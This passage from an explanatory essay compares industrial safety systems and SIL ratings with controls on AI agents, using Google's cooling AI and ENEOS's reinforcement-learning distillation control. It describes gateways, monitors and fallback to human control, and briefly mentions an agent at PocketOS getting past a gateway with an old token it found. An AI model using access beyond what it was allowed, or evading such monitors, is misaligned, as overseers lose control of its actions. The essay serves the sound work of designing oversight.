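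The company calculates the level it needs from the risk. Suppose the pressure would become dangerous once in ten years without the safety system, and the company accepts one such event in 2,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in 200 times it has to act (0.5%), which is in the range for SIL 2.

Whether the equipment achieves this depends partly on how often technicians test it. A valve that rarely moves can stick without anyone noticing. If valves stick at a rate of *λ* per year and are tested every *T* years, the average chance that a valve is stuck when it is needed is about *λT*/2, because a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. If a valve sticks once in 200 years on average, yearly tests give a 0.25% chance, which leaves some room below the limit for failures of the sensor and logic unit. Testing every four years gives 1%, twice the limit.

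Software gateways for agents, such as Google's Actus, are also separate from what they control, but they mainly check commands. A safety instrumented system measures the process itself, so it reacts to high pressure whether the cause is the controller, a technician or a broken pump. Azure's 2012 circuit breaker was closer to a safety instrumented system than to a gateway, because it counted suspect servers whatever the cause.

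It is also harder to estimate how likely a gateway is to fail than a valve. Valves mostly fail at random, so engineers can estimate the rate from maintenance records and install a second valve as a backup. A gateway is more likely to fail because nobody wrote the necessary rule. It then fails every time that rule is needed, and a second gateway with the same rules would fail too. A team could send 300 forbidden commands through its gateway and, if the gateway blocked them all, conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of commands of that kind. But this test would not cover a route the team had forgotten, such as the old token that an agent found at PocketOS.

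Safety instrumented systems also contain software, which can have design errors. Engineers keep this software simple and rarely change it, and IEC 61511 requires them to control each change. At least one senior person from outside the design team must take part in the safety assessment. By contrast, an IT company may change its gateway's rules every week.

Shutting off the steam usually makes a column safe, but a gateway that blocks a rollback leaves the payment service as slow as before.

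### How Google's cooling system gained direct control

Google's data-centre cooling went from the advice stage to the bounded automatic stage in about two years. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described neural networks that learned from past sensor readings how to reduce energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would break operating limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

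In a live test, the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. DeepMind reported that overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't reach the computers, fell by 15%. This implies that cooling made up about 38% of the overhead. In a hypothetical data centre that uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut in overhead would reduce total energy use by only 1.6%.

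Google's data centre operators prompted the move from AI recommendations to automatic control of cooling. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators told the developers that they had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread cooling over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Having operators approve each change would not have helped much, because the new system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is enough to cause approval fatigue.

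By 2018, the system controlled cooling directly in several data centres:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The system discards actions that it has little confidence in or that break limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits and carries it out.

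Google also planned in advance how to take control back from the AI. Operators can switch from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. The system makes both changes gradually to avoid jolting the equipment.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm, which they used in two commercial facilities. Every five minutes it considers about 100,000 possible combinations of settings. Several neural networks predict the results of each one, and the algorithm keeps a combination only if

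*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*.

Here *μ* is the average prediction for a measurement that has to stay below a limit *u*, *σ* is how much the networks disagree, and *α* sets how cautious the algorithm is. Suppose the water must not get warmer than 8 °C and *α* is 2. A combination with a prediction of 7.4 °C and a disagreement of 0.2 passes, because 7.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.8. Another with a cooler prediction of 7.2 °C but a disagreement of 0.5 fails, because 7.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 8.2. Among the combinations that pass, the algorithm usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement.

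Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the settings stayed within limits, but not that the results did, because the results depend on the predictions being right. Similarly, in IT, a company can guarantee that an agent restarts no more than four copies at a time, but not that payments will then take less than two seconds.

The reported savings are hard to compare. Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, less than the 40% from the advice stage. Google had limited the AI to a narrow range of settings for safety, but the measures also differ. The 40% comes from switching the recommendations on and off in one data centre, while the 30% compares several months of operation with the period before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the 30%.

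Luo and colleagues made a better comparison by letting the AI and the facility's usual rules control the cooling on alternate days. They found savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns data-centre operators that published savings may not reliably predict their own, and notes that the industry still cites Google's result from 2016.

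It is also unclear whether Google's data-centre cooling used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, but Luo and colleagues use the term for their own algorithm, which they call similar to Google's. Either way, the system chose settings and applied them without waiting for human approval.

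### Automatic control of a distillation column

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, followed a similar path. One of its columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose this task because it needed so much manual work, and did not change the controllers that already worked well.

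The control company Yokogawa had developed a reinforcement-learning system with a Japanese university. It trained the AI on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked the AI's choices against live data and past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They also asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

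The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that people essentially only had to monitor it and that all the product met the required standard. An ENEOS manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The AI had to stay within fixed limits. The plant's alarms remained active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold.

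Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls that they phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop it. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The option to return to manual control is less useful if the person on duty feels they need permission to use it, so IT teams should tell engineers in advance that they may switch an agent off without asking.

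ENEOS formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of further tests. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control and stable operation while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also said the same AI model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. However, Yokogawa later described a new version of the model that began running after the shutdown in early 2022, so it is unclear how much change the original could handle.

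ENEOS reported that by 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years without any problems caused by the model. These reports all come from the supplier and its customer, but a long period of routine use is still better evidence than a short trial. Long use also creates the situation Bainbridge described. One plant staff member called the AI's reliability "100%", and operators who joined after 2022 may have had little practice with the two valves.

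### What IT copies and what it lacks

Companies already use much of this approach for operations agents. Microsoft tells customers to begin with a period in which people approve each action, as the operators in Yokkaichi did for six months. At Google, a second system checks each action before it runs, as in the company's data centres. But an operations agent usually starts work where an industrial AI would stop. If Google's cooling AI breaks a safety limit, ordinary rules take over, whereas an operations agent is called in because a service has already failed. The industrial cases are therefore better evidence for letting software tune a healthy service, for example by choosing how many copies to run, than for letting it repair a broken one. Microsoft's automatic indexing is closer to the industrial cases than Google's AI Operator is.

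Steady operation also produces evidence much faster. If the operators in Yokkaichi adjusted the valves every 15 minutes throughout the six months, they had about 17,500 chances to compare the AI's choice with their own. An alert that fires once a week produces 26 cases in the same time. The operators' comparisons covered many ordinary conditions, but they were not independent, because conditions in a column usually change little in 15 minutes.

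The physics of a distillation column also stays the same, so engineers can build a simulator from the plant's design. A payment service may change several times a day, and its behaviour depends on other companies' software and on what customers do, so a simulator of it would need constant updating.

Independent assessment is the other large gap. Neither Google nor Yokogawa reports that an outside body certified its AI. In process plants, assessors examine the safety instrumented system, which limits harm even if the controller is wrong. Operations agents have no widely used equivalent of IEC 61511 to set a maximum failure probability for the systems that restrain them.

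A company could still build a modest version for itself. A separate monitor could count the healthy copies of the payment service and, if there were fewer than 34 of the 40, freeze all automatic changes and call an engineer. The monitor would need its own measurements and credentials that the agent could not access. The team would also have to test it by deliberately taking copies offline. If the monitor broke unnoticed once every two years on average and the team tested it every month, it would be out of action about 2% of the time, which is within the range for SIL 1.
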